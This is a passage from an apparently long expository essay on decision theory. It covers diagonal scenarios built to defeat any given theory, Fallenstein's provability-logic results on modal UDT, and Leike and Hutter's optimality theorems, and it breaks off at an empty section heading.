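That escape isn't available in drnickbone's other scenario. There are ten boxes, numbered 1 to 10, and the agent may take only one. One box holds $1,000,000. Before the agent arrived, the predictor simulated a TDT agent in this problem many times to work out how likely it was to take each box. The predictor then put the money in the box the simulated agent was least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if several tied.

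Suppose that TDT recommends a particular box, say number 7. The other nine boxes then tie at zero, the prize goes into box 1, and TDT agents get nothing. They do better by choosing at random, but not much better. Write *p*₁ to *p*₁₀ for the probabilities with which a TDT agent takes each box. The prize is wherever the probability is smallest, so

P(TDT agent wins) = min(*p*₁, …, *p*₁₀) ≤ 1/10

because ten numbers that add up to 1 can't all be greater than a tenth. Her best policy is to give every box the same chance. All ten then tie, the prize goes into box 1, and she finds it 10% of the time, for an average of $100,000. An agent with any other theory can work this out, open box 1 and collect the whole million. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent's chance falls to 0.1%, and everyone else is still certain to win.

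Randomising is usually a good defence against a predictor, but it fails in the ten-box problem. It works in a simpler game with two boxes, where the predictor runs a simulated TDT agent once and puts $100 in whichever box it didn't take. If TDT recommends tossing a fair coin, the money is equally likely to be in either box, so nobody can find it more than half the time and TDT agents do as well as everyone else. In the ten-box problem, the predictor looks at the agent's probabilities instead of a single result. When those probabilities are equal, the rule for ties puts the prize in a fixed box, however the TDT agent's dice land.

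The TDT agent could try to confuse her rivals by making herself very slightly less likely to choose box 6 than any other box. This moves the prize to box 6, and a rival has to calculate her odds just as precisely to find it. But it also lowers her chance of winning the prize to slightly below 10%.

Hoang (2020) proves a related result in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* that doesn't require simulating a follower of any theory. Hoang divides an agent into a part that forms beliefs and a part that makes decisions. The believing part is never quite certain what the deciding part will do, so it gives every option some probability. The agent faces *n* boxes and is sure that the predictor has all her data and knows the probabilities she started from. The predictor can therefore calculate how likely she thinks she is to take each box. It puts the prize in the lowest-numbered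 box to which she gives a probability of 1/*n* or less, and there must be at least one such box.

The agent can do the same calculation, so she knows where the prize is. Yet she gives herself a chance of at most 1/*n* of taking it, so with ten boxes she must be at least 90% sure that she will choose the wrong one. The theorem limits only what she can expect of herself. Her deciding part could still open the right box, in which case she would get the prize and her forecast of herself would have been poor.

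Hoang points out that the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. In that framework, the reward for an act can't depend on the probability the agent assigned to performing it. Hoang doubts that real agents have this protection, because they are part of the world and others can study them.

### Skalse's two boxes

The ten-box problem relies on probabilities and a rule for ties. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, uses only two boxes and a simple condition. Suppose followers of a theory, XDT, did at least as well as anyone else in every fair problem. Skalse constructs the following scenario, DP(XDT), and provisionally assumes that it is fair.

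An agent must take one of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. Whoever set up the boxes left the opaque one empty if XDT permits taking it in this scenario, and otherwise put $2,000 in it. The agent knows this rule.

Skalse also assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option. A theory that strictly requires ratifiability fails this condition in Death in Damascus. For any theory that meets it, there are three cases, and in each of them Skalse describes a rival theory, YDT, that does better:

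| XDT permits | Opaque box holds | XDT's followers get | YDT recommends | YDT's followers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | The opaque box | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | The transparent box | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 × (1 − *p*) on average | The transparent box | $1,000 |

In the bottom row, *p* is the probability that an XDT agent takes the opaque box. If XDT permits her to set *p* to zero, she may happen to do so, and then nobody does better than her. (Skalse's text has this lucky agent taking the opaque box, which must be a slip, because that box is empty whenever XDT permits taking it.) But she could also have followed XDT and left with nothing, so following XDT doesn't guarantee that she does as well as other people.

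Adding an exception to XDT doesn't solve the problem, because Skalse's method also applies to the amended theory. Let XDT+ be the theory "follow XDT, except in DP(XDT), where you should take the better box". Its followers do fine in DP(XDT), because XDT's advice determines what is in the opaque box and XDT+ departs from that advice. But the method also produces DP(XDT+), where XDT+'s advice determines what is in the box. An exception for that scenario would give a third theory with a third scenario. Even a theory with infinitely many exceptions would have such a scenario, because it would still be a single theory.

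Some theories give different advice to agents with different priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. For these theories, "XDT permits" is ambiguous. Skalse handles this by including a prior, *D*, in the rule. The opaque box holds $2,000 if the theory doesn't permit agents with prior *D* to take it. This defeats followers of the theory who have that prior.

YDT is no better off than XDT, because DP(YDT) defeats it. EDT and CDT, for example, can each beat the other in this way. In DP(EDT), an EDT agent who knows that she follows EDT treats taking the opaque box as proof that EDT permits taking it, and therefore that the box is empty. She takes the transparent box, which holds $1,000. A CDT agent in the same scenario works out that EDT recommends the transparent box, infers that the opaque one holds $2,000, and takes the opaque one.

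CDT's recommendation is harder to determine in DP(CDT). If a CDT agent becomes sure that the opaque box is full, CDT recommends taking it, which means that it was empty. If she becomes sure that it is empty, CDT recommends leaving it, which means that it was full. The traveller in Damascus faces much the same problem. But the table covers every recommendation CDT could end up making. An EDT agent who can work out that recommendation takes whichever box is better, and never does worse than the CDT agent.

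Sjölander's optimality theorem for personal decision theory (PDT) is correct, but it doesn't protect PDT from Skalse's method because it doesn't cover DP(PDT). That scenario meets Sjölander's condition that a theory affects utility only through the act, since everyone who takes a given box gets the same amount. But Sjölander also assumes that PDT agents know exactly what each act would bring them, and in DP(PDT) they can't. They would take the opaque box if they knew it was full, but then it would be empty, and they would leave it if they knew it was empty, but then it would be full.

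### The general recipe

All these constructions use the same method. The builder picks a theory and describes a scenario that includes her rule for setting the payoffs. She works out what the theory recommends in that scenario, then attaches the better reward to something else. If the theory recommends a single option, she can reward any other. If it recommends choosing at random, she can reward the option it makes least likely, as drnickbone does. If it permits every option, she can make one of them worse, as Skalse does.

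Scenarios of this kind are called diagonal because of where they fall in a table. If each row is a theory and each column is the scenario built to defeat it, in the same order, the diagonal cells pair each theory with its own scenario. In every one of those cells, the theory's followers do worse than they might have done with another theory. The mathematician Georg Cantor used the same pattern in 1891 to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of two symbols. He constructed a missing sequence that differs from the first sequence on the list in its first symbol, from the second in its second symbol, and so on.

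Yudkowsky and Soares describe a diagonal scenario against FDT in a footnote of the paper that introduced the theory. Somebody keeps a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while CDT and EDT agents might win it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair to her, but admit they have no principled way to say why.

*How can we compare decision theories?* gives a similar but simpler argument from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Any strategy that ever cooperates earns less than it could have against an opponent who always defects. Any strategy that opens by defecting earns less than it could have against "Grim", which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. No strategy is best against every opponent, because doing as well as possible against these two would require opening by cooperating and also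 never cooperating. Neither of these opponents even needs to know whom it is playing.

### What the builder has to compute

As Skalse notes, the builder of a diagonal scenario only has to be able to compute what XDT recommends, and this must be possible if anyone is to use XDT. The builder doesn't need to know who will face the scenario or what theory she follows, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem must forecast what a particular person will do. Everybody in a diagonal scenario finds the same boxes with the same contents, so XDT's defenders can't say, as causal theorists say of one-boxers, that the winners simply had more money in front of them.

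Some of drnickbone's readers suspected that the construction was circular, because the predictor has to simulate an agent in a scenario whose contents depend on the result of that simulation. But the simulated agent only needs a description of the rules, which mentions the simulation without giving its result. If the builder is given the agent as a computer program, they can run it once on this description and fill the boxes according to its choice. The real agent then reads the same description.

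The construction fails if the agent tries to find the answer by running a copy of herself, because each copy will run another copy, endlessly. A commenter on drnickbone's post suspected that a CDT agent would get stuck in this loop in a ten-box problem built for CDT. Neither the builder nor the agent would then have an answer, and a theory that gives no advice doesn't meet Skalse's condition. Rivals can run XDT's calculation without looping because it doesn't include their own, but a rival without enough computing power to finish it could easily open the wrong box.

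### Can an agent hide behind random numbers?

Kosoy hoped that a theory could avoid defeat by randomising. In the version she calls the diagonal problem, the predictor runs XDT and penalises the agent if her choice matches XDT's. If XDT recommends each option with equal probability, everybody runs the same risk, so XDT's followers do no worse than anyone else. The same is true if the penalty depends on how likely XDT was to make the agent's choice. In another version, the predictor copies the real agent, runs the copy many times, and penalises the agent if the copy's choices follow a pattern specified in advance. The agent knows the pattern, so she can avoid it.

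A hybrid of these scenarios is harder to escape. The predictor measures how often copies of the real agent choose each option, does the same for copies of an agent who follows XDT, and penalises the real agent if the two sets of frequencies nearly match. If she follows XDT, randomising won't help her, because the XDT copies randomise in the same way. The predictor doesn't penalise agents whose frequencies differ more from XDT's.

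Kosoy's solution is to give the agent a password, made of random bits that her designer generates before the predictor copies her. All her copies share the password and nobody else can read it. The copies consult it and choose alike, while the XDT agent that the predictor runs for comparison doesn't have it. A commenter complained that this defeats the purpose of having a predictor. Kosoy replied that many problems involving predictors remain, including Newcomb's, where an agent with a password can still take one box and have the predictor foresee it.

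One of drnickbone's readers had already suggested something similar for the ten-box problem. Suppose the source code of every TDT agent includes one random bit. Agents with a 0 always take box 1, and agents with a 1 always take box 2. If the predictor simulates an agent with a 0, the prize goes into box 2, and if it simulates one with a 1, the prize goes into box 1. A real TDT agent wins whenever her bit differs from the simulated agent's, which happens half the time. A rival who doesn't know the simulated agent's bit can't do better than that, so TDT agents no longer do worse than such rivals.

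This works only because the predictor kept the same bit through all its simulations. If it draws a new bit for each run, it finds that TDT agents take box 1 half the time and box 2 the other half. It then puts the prize in box 3, where every rival will look and no TDT agent will. TDT agents would have to return to choosing evenly among all ten boxes, with a 10% chance of winning. If the predictor instead copies the real agent's bit, every simulated agent takes the same box as she does, and she never finds the prize. The scenario's builder can read the theory, including how it uses random bits, before deciding how to run the simulations, and can therefore always limit its followers to a 10% chance at most.

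## What has been proved about a best decision theory?

Skalse and drnickbone argued informally that every decision theory has some scenario in which its followers do worse than other people. Turning that argument into a theorem requires exact definitions of a decision theory and a scenario. The researcher Benja Fallenstein supplied them in November 2014, using a branch of logic that deals with what a formal system can and can't prove. The same definitions also led to a more encouraging result, that a version of UDT can solve any problem of a certain kind if it has the right axioms.

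### Theories and problems as formulas

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard system of axioms for the whole numbers. Provability logic adds one symbol, the box □, to ordinary logic. For a statement *s*, □*s* means "PA proves *s*". With ¬ for "not" and ⊥ for a contradiction, □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out, provability in a fixed system of arithmetic has a single clear meaning, unlike necessity or knowledge.

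Everything PA proves is true, but it doesn't prove every truth. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system like PA can't prove its own consistency, ¬□⊥, so that statement is true but PA doesn't prove it. Martin Löb proved that if PA proves "if *s* is provable, then *s*", it also proves *s*.

In Fallenstein's setting, an agent is a list of formulas, one for each action, and exactly one of the formulas is true. The formula A₁, for example, means that the agent takes action 1. A universe is a similar list with one formula for each outcome, ordered from best to worst. A decision problem is a universe with a gap where an agent goes, and a decision theory is an agent with a gap where a universe goes.

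A problem can run the agent, so its formulas can use the agent's action directly. A theory can mention the universe only inside a box, which means "PA proves". The agent can therefore find out whether PA proves that an action leads to an outcome, but it can't run the universe to see what happens, because if each ran the other, neither would finish. Theories that obey this restriction are called modal because the box comes from modal logic.

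The agent and the universe now refer to each other, so their definitions are circular. A circular definition can have no solution, as with "this sentence is false", or more than one, as with "this sentence is true". If every reference back to the sentence is inside a box, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that a solution exists, and PA proves that any two solutions are equivalent. Suppose *s* is true exactly when PA proves *s*. PA then proves "if *s* is provable, then *s*", so by Löb's theorem it proves *s*, and *s* is true.

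In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used this to study programs that can read each other's source code. Their program FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also looks possible because each copy's choice depends on the other's.

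For any modal theory T and any problem P, the fixed-point theorem provides an agent A and a universe U such that:

A ↔ T(U)

U ↔ P(A)

The symbol ↔ means "exactly when". A does what T recommends in U, and U is what P becomes when A faces it. So every modal theory yields a definite action and a definite outcome in every problem.

### Problems where only the action matters

Anyone can defeat a theory by punishing its followers by name, so Fallenstein considered only extensional problems. In an extensional problem, any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome:

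(A ↔ B) → (P(A) ↔ P(B))

A problem is provably extensional if the logic proves this formula for it. An easy way to guarantee this is never to put the agent's action inside a box.

Some versions of Newcomb's problem pass the test. In one, the predictor runs the agent's program and fills the opaque box if the program one-boxes. Every one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and every two-boxer gets $1,000, however they reached their decision. A game that pays agents for following a named theory fails the test, because two agents can make the same choice for different reasons and receive different amounts.

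An extensional problem amounts to a list of actions and their outcomes. Choosing from the list would be easy, but an agent may be unable to work out from the problem's description which outcome goes with each action.

### A problem for every theory

Take any modal theory T, with at least two actions and two outcomes. Fallenstein's proof constructs an extensional problem in which T gets only the second-best outcome:

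1. Write a template F(*a*, *b*) with gaps for two agents. If they take different actions, the result is the best outcome. If they take the same action, it is the second-best.
2. Find an agent B that does what T recommends in the universe F(B, B). The fixed-point theorem guarantees that B exists.
3. Put B permanently in the second gap. This gives the problem P(*a*) = F(*a*, B), which rewards an agent for acting differently from B.
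4. Check that P is extensional. It is, because *a* never appears inside a box.
5. Work out what T does in P. By step 2, B does what T recommends in F(B, B), which is the same universe as P(B). So B fits the definition of T's agent in P, and since any two solutions agree, T's agent acts as B does. It gets the second-best outcome.

A very simple rival gets the best outcome in this problem. If T takes action 1, the rival can be "always take action 2", which is also a modal theory. Nobody would want to follow that rule in general, so the proof doesn't supply a better theory than T. But the proof works for any modal theory T, so no modal theory is best in every extensional problem.

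Unlike Fallenstein's theorem, Skalse's argument covers theories that permit several options or randomise. But the theorem avoids any worry about circularity or endless simulation.

### A version of UDT for every problem

Vladimir Slepnev devised modal UDT, the most studied modal theory. An agent using it considers the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions in order and looks for a proof of "if I take this action, I get this outcome". It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof, or a default action if it finds none.

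In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein apply this procedure to a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. The payoffs are 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The agent finds no proof that either action leads to 3, because the copies always act alike. It then tries 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to that payoff, and cooperates.

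In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so if PA proved that the agent won't take action 1, it would also prove "if I take action 1, I get the best outcome". An agent that acted on this proof would take action 1, making PA's first conclusion false. PA never proves anything false, so an agent can't act on such a proof about its own choice. This protection doesn't apply when the procedure evaluates another program's choice. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always picks "low" from the options high, medium and low. When used to judge which option is best for that program, the procedure may select "medium", because PA proves that the program won't pick it. They also acknowledge that no real computer can always determine whether a proof exists, so they offer the procedure as a definition of choosing well and not as a practical method.

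Sometimes PA doesn't prove what modal UDT needs to know, but one can give it extra axioms. Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem, there is a set of true axioms with which modal UDT gets the best outcome that any agent could get there. (Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Soares had earlier proved a similar result for agents that search only for proofs up to a certain length.)

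The proof uses a list of which outcome each action leads to as the extra axioms. Modal UDT can then prove that the best action leads to the best available outcome, so its search stops there at the latest. It can't stop earlier on a false statement that some action leads to something better, because PA and the extra axioms together prove only true statements.

This result doesn't conflict with the previous one, but it is easy to misread. Compare two claims:

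- For every provably extensional problem, some version of modal UDT is optimal.
- Some version of modal UDT is optimal in every provably extensional problem.

Only the upper claim is true. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. The lower claim would contradict the diagonal theorem, because modal UDT with any fixed extra axiom φ is itself a modal theory. The logic can express "*s* is provable from PA and φ" with the ordinary formula □(φ → *s*).

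Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff later found that the axioms needn't be tailored to each problem. Let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, let PA+2 add that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For each provably extensional problem, modal UDT is optimal with every theory from some point in this series onward.

For example, in the diagonal problem for modal UDT with PA alone, with two actions and two outcomes, that version takes action 1 and gets the second-best outcome. PA proves that it will get the second-best outcome, but doesn't prove that it will take action 1. PA+2 does prove that it will take action 1, so a version that uses PA+2 takes action 2 in the same problem and gets the best outcome. But the PA+2 version gets only the second-best outcome in the diagonal problem built for it.

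For any finite list of provably extensional problems, some version of modal UDT far enough along the series is optimal in all of them. That version still has its own diagonal problem, which isn't on the list. So even a perfect score on a long list of extensional problems doesn't show that a theory is best in every extensional problem.

The optimality theorem is also less impressive than it sounds, since its proof gives modal UDT the answers, much as Sjölander's theorem gave them to followers of PDT. The computer scientist Paul Christiano suggested a more demanding comparison, with other modal theories. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that, on any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any other modal theory, provided that modal UDT's axioms are enough to prove what the other theory does and what it gets.

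Because the problem is extensional, taking the rival's action would get modal UDT the same outcome, and modal UDT can prove this without knowing what any other action would bring. Its search therefore either reaches that action and outcome or stops earlier at an outcome at least as good. So a modal rival can do better in an extensional problem only if modal UDT's axioms are too weak to establish the rival's result.

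### Universes that predict the agent

These guarantees apply when the universe runs the agent. Patrick LaVictoire showed that they fail when it tries to prove what the agent will do. His example has two universes, each with a good outcome and a bad one, and the agent can either do *a* or not:

| | The outcome is good exactly when | A theory that succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Universe 1 | PA proves that the agent does *a* | Always do *a* |
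| Universe 2 | PA proves that the agent doesn't do *a* | Never do *a* |

No modal theory gets the good outcome in both universes. If one did, PA would prove that the theory does *a* in Universe 1 and doesn't do it in Universe 2.

If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every formula that begins with a box would be true. A modal theory mentions the universe only inside boxes, so it would act the same way in both universes. PA itself proves that if PA is inconsistent, the theory acts the same way in both. But PA also proves that the theory doesn't act the same way in both. From these two results, PA would prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible.

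Neither universe is extensional, as is especially clear from the theory that does *a* exactly when PA proves that the outcome will be good. In Universe 1 this theory does *a*, PA proves that it does, and it gets the good outcome. In Universe 2, which is meant to reward not doing *a*, the theory doesn't do *a*, but only because PA has no proof that the outcome will be good. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, so the theory gets the bad outcome, while "never do *a*" gets the good one for the same behaviour.

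LaVictoire's result is stronger than the diagonal theorem in one way, because every modal theory fails in at least one of this pair's two universes, whereas a diagonal problem defeats the theory it was built for and may be easy for others. For any finite list of provably extensional problems, some version of modal UDT can handle the whole list, but no version can handle this pair.

The result depends on the restriction to modal theories. A program that could read the universe's source code could check which of the two universes it was in and act accordingly, and PA could prove what it would do. But such a program would be fragile, because it might fail to recognise a universe rewritten in different code.

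Fallenstein found a problem in which modal UDT with PA does worse than a much simpler agent. Action 2 always brings a middling outcome. Action 1 brings the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it brings the worst. An agent that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome, but modal UDT takes action 2. PA proves that if modal UDT takes action 1, then PA proves that it doesn't. It follows that if modal UDT takes action 1, it gets the worst outcome.

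That conditional is true only because modal UDT never takes action 1, so it is a poor guide to what would have happened if modal UDT had taken that action. FDT agents face a similar difficulty with the outputs they have to imagine. Stronger axioms don't always help. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes a version of modal UDT that moves to a stronger system whenever a search fails, and an agent that always takes the same action can still outperform it.

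Barasz and colleagues ran into related obstacles when they looked for a best program in their prisoner's dilemma. As in the repeated game, no program is best against every opponent, since some opponent could cooperate with everyone except that program. Limiting the contest to modal agents doesn't solve this, because if two modal agents ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. One example is TrollBot, which rewards programs for letting others exploit them. It cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program would cooperate with an opponent that always defects. Barasz and colleagues wouldn't expect to meet such an agent naturally, and they leave open whether some useful definition of "best" can be found.

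### When every policy is optimal

Researchers who study learning agents have looked for weaker definitions of "best". One is Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that AIXI, his model of an ideal learner, is Pareto optimal, and he considered this property necessary for any agent that aims to be optimal.

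This condition excludes no policy. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that every policy, including one that never does anything, is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. If a rival policy did at least as well as policy π everywhere and better somewhere, the two would have to act differently after some history of observations and actions. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" that reproduces this history, then forever gives a reward of 1 to an agent that acts as π does at that point and 0 to any other agent. The rival does worse than π in this environment, so it cannot do at least as well everywhere.

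A computer can run a buddy environment even if it can't compute the policy π, because the environment has to store only one history and one action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) extended the theorem to policies that choose at random.

A buddy environment is much like a diagonal scenario in reverse, since it rewards only agents that do what π does. If a test set can include such environments, almost any theory can avoid having a rival that beats it in every case, so the lack of such a rival is no evidence in a theory's favour.

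The obvious remedy is to average the results. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by the reward it gets in each computable environment, weighted by how simple the environment is:

score(π) = Σ *w*(ν) × *V*(π, ν)

Here ν ranges over the environments, *w* is the weight of each, and *V* is the reward, from 0 to 1, that π gets there. An environment is simple if a short program can produce it, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for some purposes but can reverse the ranking in this measure.

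Leike and Hutter show this by choosing an AIXI agent and then choosing weights that make it score badly. They give 99% of the weight to one environment, in which the agent's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent scores at most 0.01, while policies that start with a different action score at least 0.99. They also prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some weights bring its intelligence score as close as one likes to the highest possible.

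These theorems show that scoring by payoff over all possible problems requires weighting the problems, and that agents following the same decision theory can end up at opposite ends of the ranking. They don't compare CDT with EDT. Every AIXI agent maximises expected reward, and the agents differ only in their initial beliefs. The environments respond to an agent's actions and not to forecasts of them, so CDT and EDT agents with the same beliefs would agree on what to do.

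Some weights may still be more reasonable than others. Leike and Hutter consider the weights used in their proofs unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural choice. Markus Müller tried to find one by rating each universal machine (in effect, each programming language) by how easily the others can simulate it. His method requires a stable set of ratings, and none exists.

### Giving every problem equal weight

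One could try to avoid the difficulty by giving every possible problem the same weight. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems describe how learning algorithms perform under that weighting.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with a learner that predicts each morning, for three days, whether its oatmeal will be tasty, based on the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible algorithms. Every algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every algorithm is wrong half the time on average.

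The result depends mainly on the assumption of equal likelihood. Under that assumption, the learner can infer nothing about the third breakfast from two tasty ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years. If every sequence of colours is equally likely, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. All learning algorithms do equally well in such a world because none of them can learn anything.

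Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he never recommended the assumption. He uses it to show that an algorithm that does well on some problems must do correspondingly badly on the rest. Researchers often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, testing them on data held back from training and keeping the one that does best. Keeping the one that does worst would work just as well on average over all possible problems. Wolpert adds that anyone justifying an algorithm has to argue for a distribution of problems that favours it, and can't just say that real problems aren't uniformly distributed.

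Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is on Wolpert to justify the uniform distribution, because his claim that all algorithms are equivalent depends on it. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to entire learning situations. They accept a weaker claim that needs no distribution. For any algorithm that goes from data alone to a conclusion, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. They cite results by Gordon Belot in which every algorithm has a rival that succeeds in all the same cases and in others too, so no algorithm is best.

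The strong claim doesn't apply to decision theories. A learner has to guess what it hasn't seen, while agents in the standard thought experiments have an accurate description of their situation. If two boxes are accurately labeled as holding $10 and $5, followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all take the $10, and followers of "evil-CDT", which always picks the worst option, take the $5. For evil-CDT to do equally well on average, the test set would have to contain matching problems in which the labels are swapped. Assuming that the labels carry no information is as hard to defend as assuming that a thousand years of blue skies carry none.

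The weaker claim does carry over, at least for modal theories, because Fallenstein's diagonal theorem has the same form. For every modal theory, there is an extensional problem in which some other theory does better. This result doesn't require assigning weights to problems.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the usual learning methods can be justified despite the weaker claim, because they don't work from data alone. The user also supplies a model, a set of hypotheses to consider, and a method such as cross-validation provably performs well relative to that model. Christiano's comparison gives modal UDT a similar guarantee relative to its starting axioms.

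## Do built-to-order scenarios count against the theories they defeat?

In Skalse's two-box scenario, people who follow the targeted theory, XDT, usually leave with less money than people who follow some rival theory. Nobody disputes the amounts, but XDT's defenders can deny that the difference shows a fault in XDT. They can argue this in several ways, some of which would also rule out comparisons that the defenders who use them want to keep.

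### Are the two agents facing the same problem?

An XDT agent who knows her own theory is sure that the opaque box is empty if she takes it. A follower of the rival theory learns nothing like that from her own choice. The two agents have seen the same boxes and heard the same rules, yet they disagree about how likely the box is to be full if they take it. One could say that they are therefore facing different problems. Skalse takes this reply seriously, and distinguishes three ways in which two situations can be equivalent:

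- Physical equivalence: the same states and acts are possible, the acts have the same effects, and the outcomes have the same utilities.
- Experiential equivalence: the agents observe the same things before they choose.
- Epistemic equivalence: the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

Physically equivalent situations are usually also equivalent in the other two ways. In Skalse's scenario, the agents have the same observations but different beliefs, so anyone who requires epistemic equivalence can reject the comparison.

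But this requirement would also rule out many comparisons in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent and a CDT agent who know their own theories have different expectations about what is in the opaque box, so their situations are epistemically equivalent only if the agents can't predict their own choices. An evidentialist who defends EDT this way therefore faces Weatherson's objection to the argument from riches.

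Causal theorists have a different complaint about Newcomb's problem, which is that the boxes hold different amounts for different people. Skalse's definition of physical equivalence doesn't capture this, because it covers how the environment works and not which state it happens to be in. Adding the complaint as a separate requirement gives four tests:

| Do both agents have the same… | Newcomb's problem | Skalse's two boxes |
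|---|---|---|
| rules, acts and payoffs? | Yes | Yes |
| observations? | Yes | Yes |
| box contents? | Usually not | Yes |
| beliefs, if they know their own theories? | No | No |

No test in the table excludes Skalse's scenario and keeps Newcomb's problem.

FDT's defenders face the same difficulty. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* responds to Schwarz's story about the miserable parent by requiring that a problem give every theory the same payoffs and probabilities. In the story, FDT agents and CDT agents have very different chances of never having existed, so the post calls the comparison unfair. But in Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent has a 99% chance of finding a full box and a CDT agent has a 1% chance, so the requirement, read literally, would also rule out the best-known case in FDT's favour.

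### Could the loser still have chosen rightly?

A sensible choice can turn out worse than a foolish one. For example, buying a lottery ticket is usually a mistake even if the ticket wins. Skalse points out that this doesn't directly excuse a bad result with the two boxes, because the agent isn't short of information. The rules and the content of XDT together determine what is in the opaque box.

A better version of the excuse is that XDT makes the best recommendation it could. Its followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one, so the other $1,000 was never available to them.

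FDT and EDT both lead their followers to this conclusion. A CDT agent can't easily use the argument, because on her theory the contents are already fixed and what she would have found under different advice is irrelevant.

Skalse also objects that a follower of the rival theory takes the opaque box and gets $2,000, and it would be odd to call that a mistake. So we'd have to say that two people in front of identical boxes should do different things because they follow different theories. Skalse doesn't know how to spell that out, and suspects it would amount to saying that they face different problems after all.

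The excuse is also limited, because it shows only that an agent should take the transparent box if she follows XDT. But the builder's rule refers to XDT and not to her, so if she could change theories before choosing, she would do better to follow the rival.

### Did the winner just have longer to think?

A CDT agent who beats a UDT agent in a scenario built to defeat UDT has to think for longer, because she must work out what UDT recommends before making her own decision. Christiano made this point in response to Fallenstein's theorem. On this view, the scenario is just a computational question slightly too hard for UDT, and nobody should expect a UDT agent with ten years to think to match a CDT agent with eleven. Christiano suggested telling the UDT agent what the CDT agent decides and seeing whether the UDT agent still does worse.

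That helps in a scenario like Fallenstein's, where the best outcome goes to anyone who acts differently from a fixed copy. If a UDT agent hears what the winner did and the copy didn't hear it, she can do the same and get the same reward.

But the scenario's builder can give the simulated copy the same information, as Christiano soon noticed. Suppose the predictor in a Newcomb variant fills the opaque box if a simulated UDT agent takes only that box, and both the simulated agent and the real one have heard that CDT agents take both boxes. The real UDT agent now knows how to make $1,001,000. But if she takes both boxes, so does the simulated agent, and the opaque box is empty. She therefore takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000, which is $1,000 less than the CDT agent gets. None of that difference comes from her being slower.

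Thinking time can't explain Fallenstein's own result either. The rival there is "always take action 2", which requires no thought. It wins because Fallenstein chose it after working out what the targeted theory would do.

### Does it matter that every theory has one?

The simplest reply is that if every theory has a diagonal scenario, the fact that CDT or EDT has one is no reason to prefer the other. This is correct as far as it goes. A critic who presents a scenario built to defeat one theory should expect others to rebuild it to defeat the critic's own.

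The rebuilt version has to work, however. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* claims that Schwarz's parenthood story can be reversed by making the father follow CDT, so that FDT agents would stay childless and happy while CDT agents would almost certainly never exist. But a father who follows CDT stays childless whatever theory his child would have followed, so FDT agents would be just as unlikely to exist. Schwarz's story may still be unfair to FDT, but this version doesn't reverse it.

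The reply also concerns only whether a defeating scenario exists, and theories can differ in how well they do in the scenarios built to defeat them. In the Newcomb variant, followers of a theory that loses to its rivals still get a million dollars, while followers of one that is never beaten get $1,000. Comparing theories by these amounts would require a way to decide which scenarios matter, which the recipe doesn't provide.

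### Who would bother to build one?

Some people may answer that they will never face Skalse's boxes in practice. People have often defended CDT against Newcomb's problem in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, grant that someone could think one-boxing is rational and still stick with CDT, because she can expect to lose only a negligible amount of money by it in real life.

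This is a good defence against most diagonal scenarios. Somebody has to put the money in the boxes, and Skalse's builder may have to give each visitor $1,000 or $2,000. That isn't profitable, so we have no reason to expect such builders to exist.

A scenario's rarity would be a poor defence of a theory if the theory's followers lost money to whoever set the scenario up. People would then have a reason to set it up, and the more widely the theory was used, the more they could gain. How often the scenario occurred would therefore depend partly on which theory people followed. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that followers of CDT can lose money in this way.

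### The Adversarial Offer

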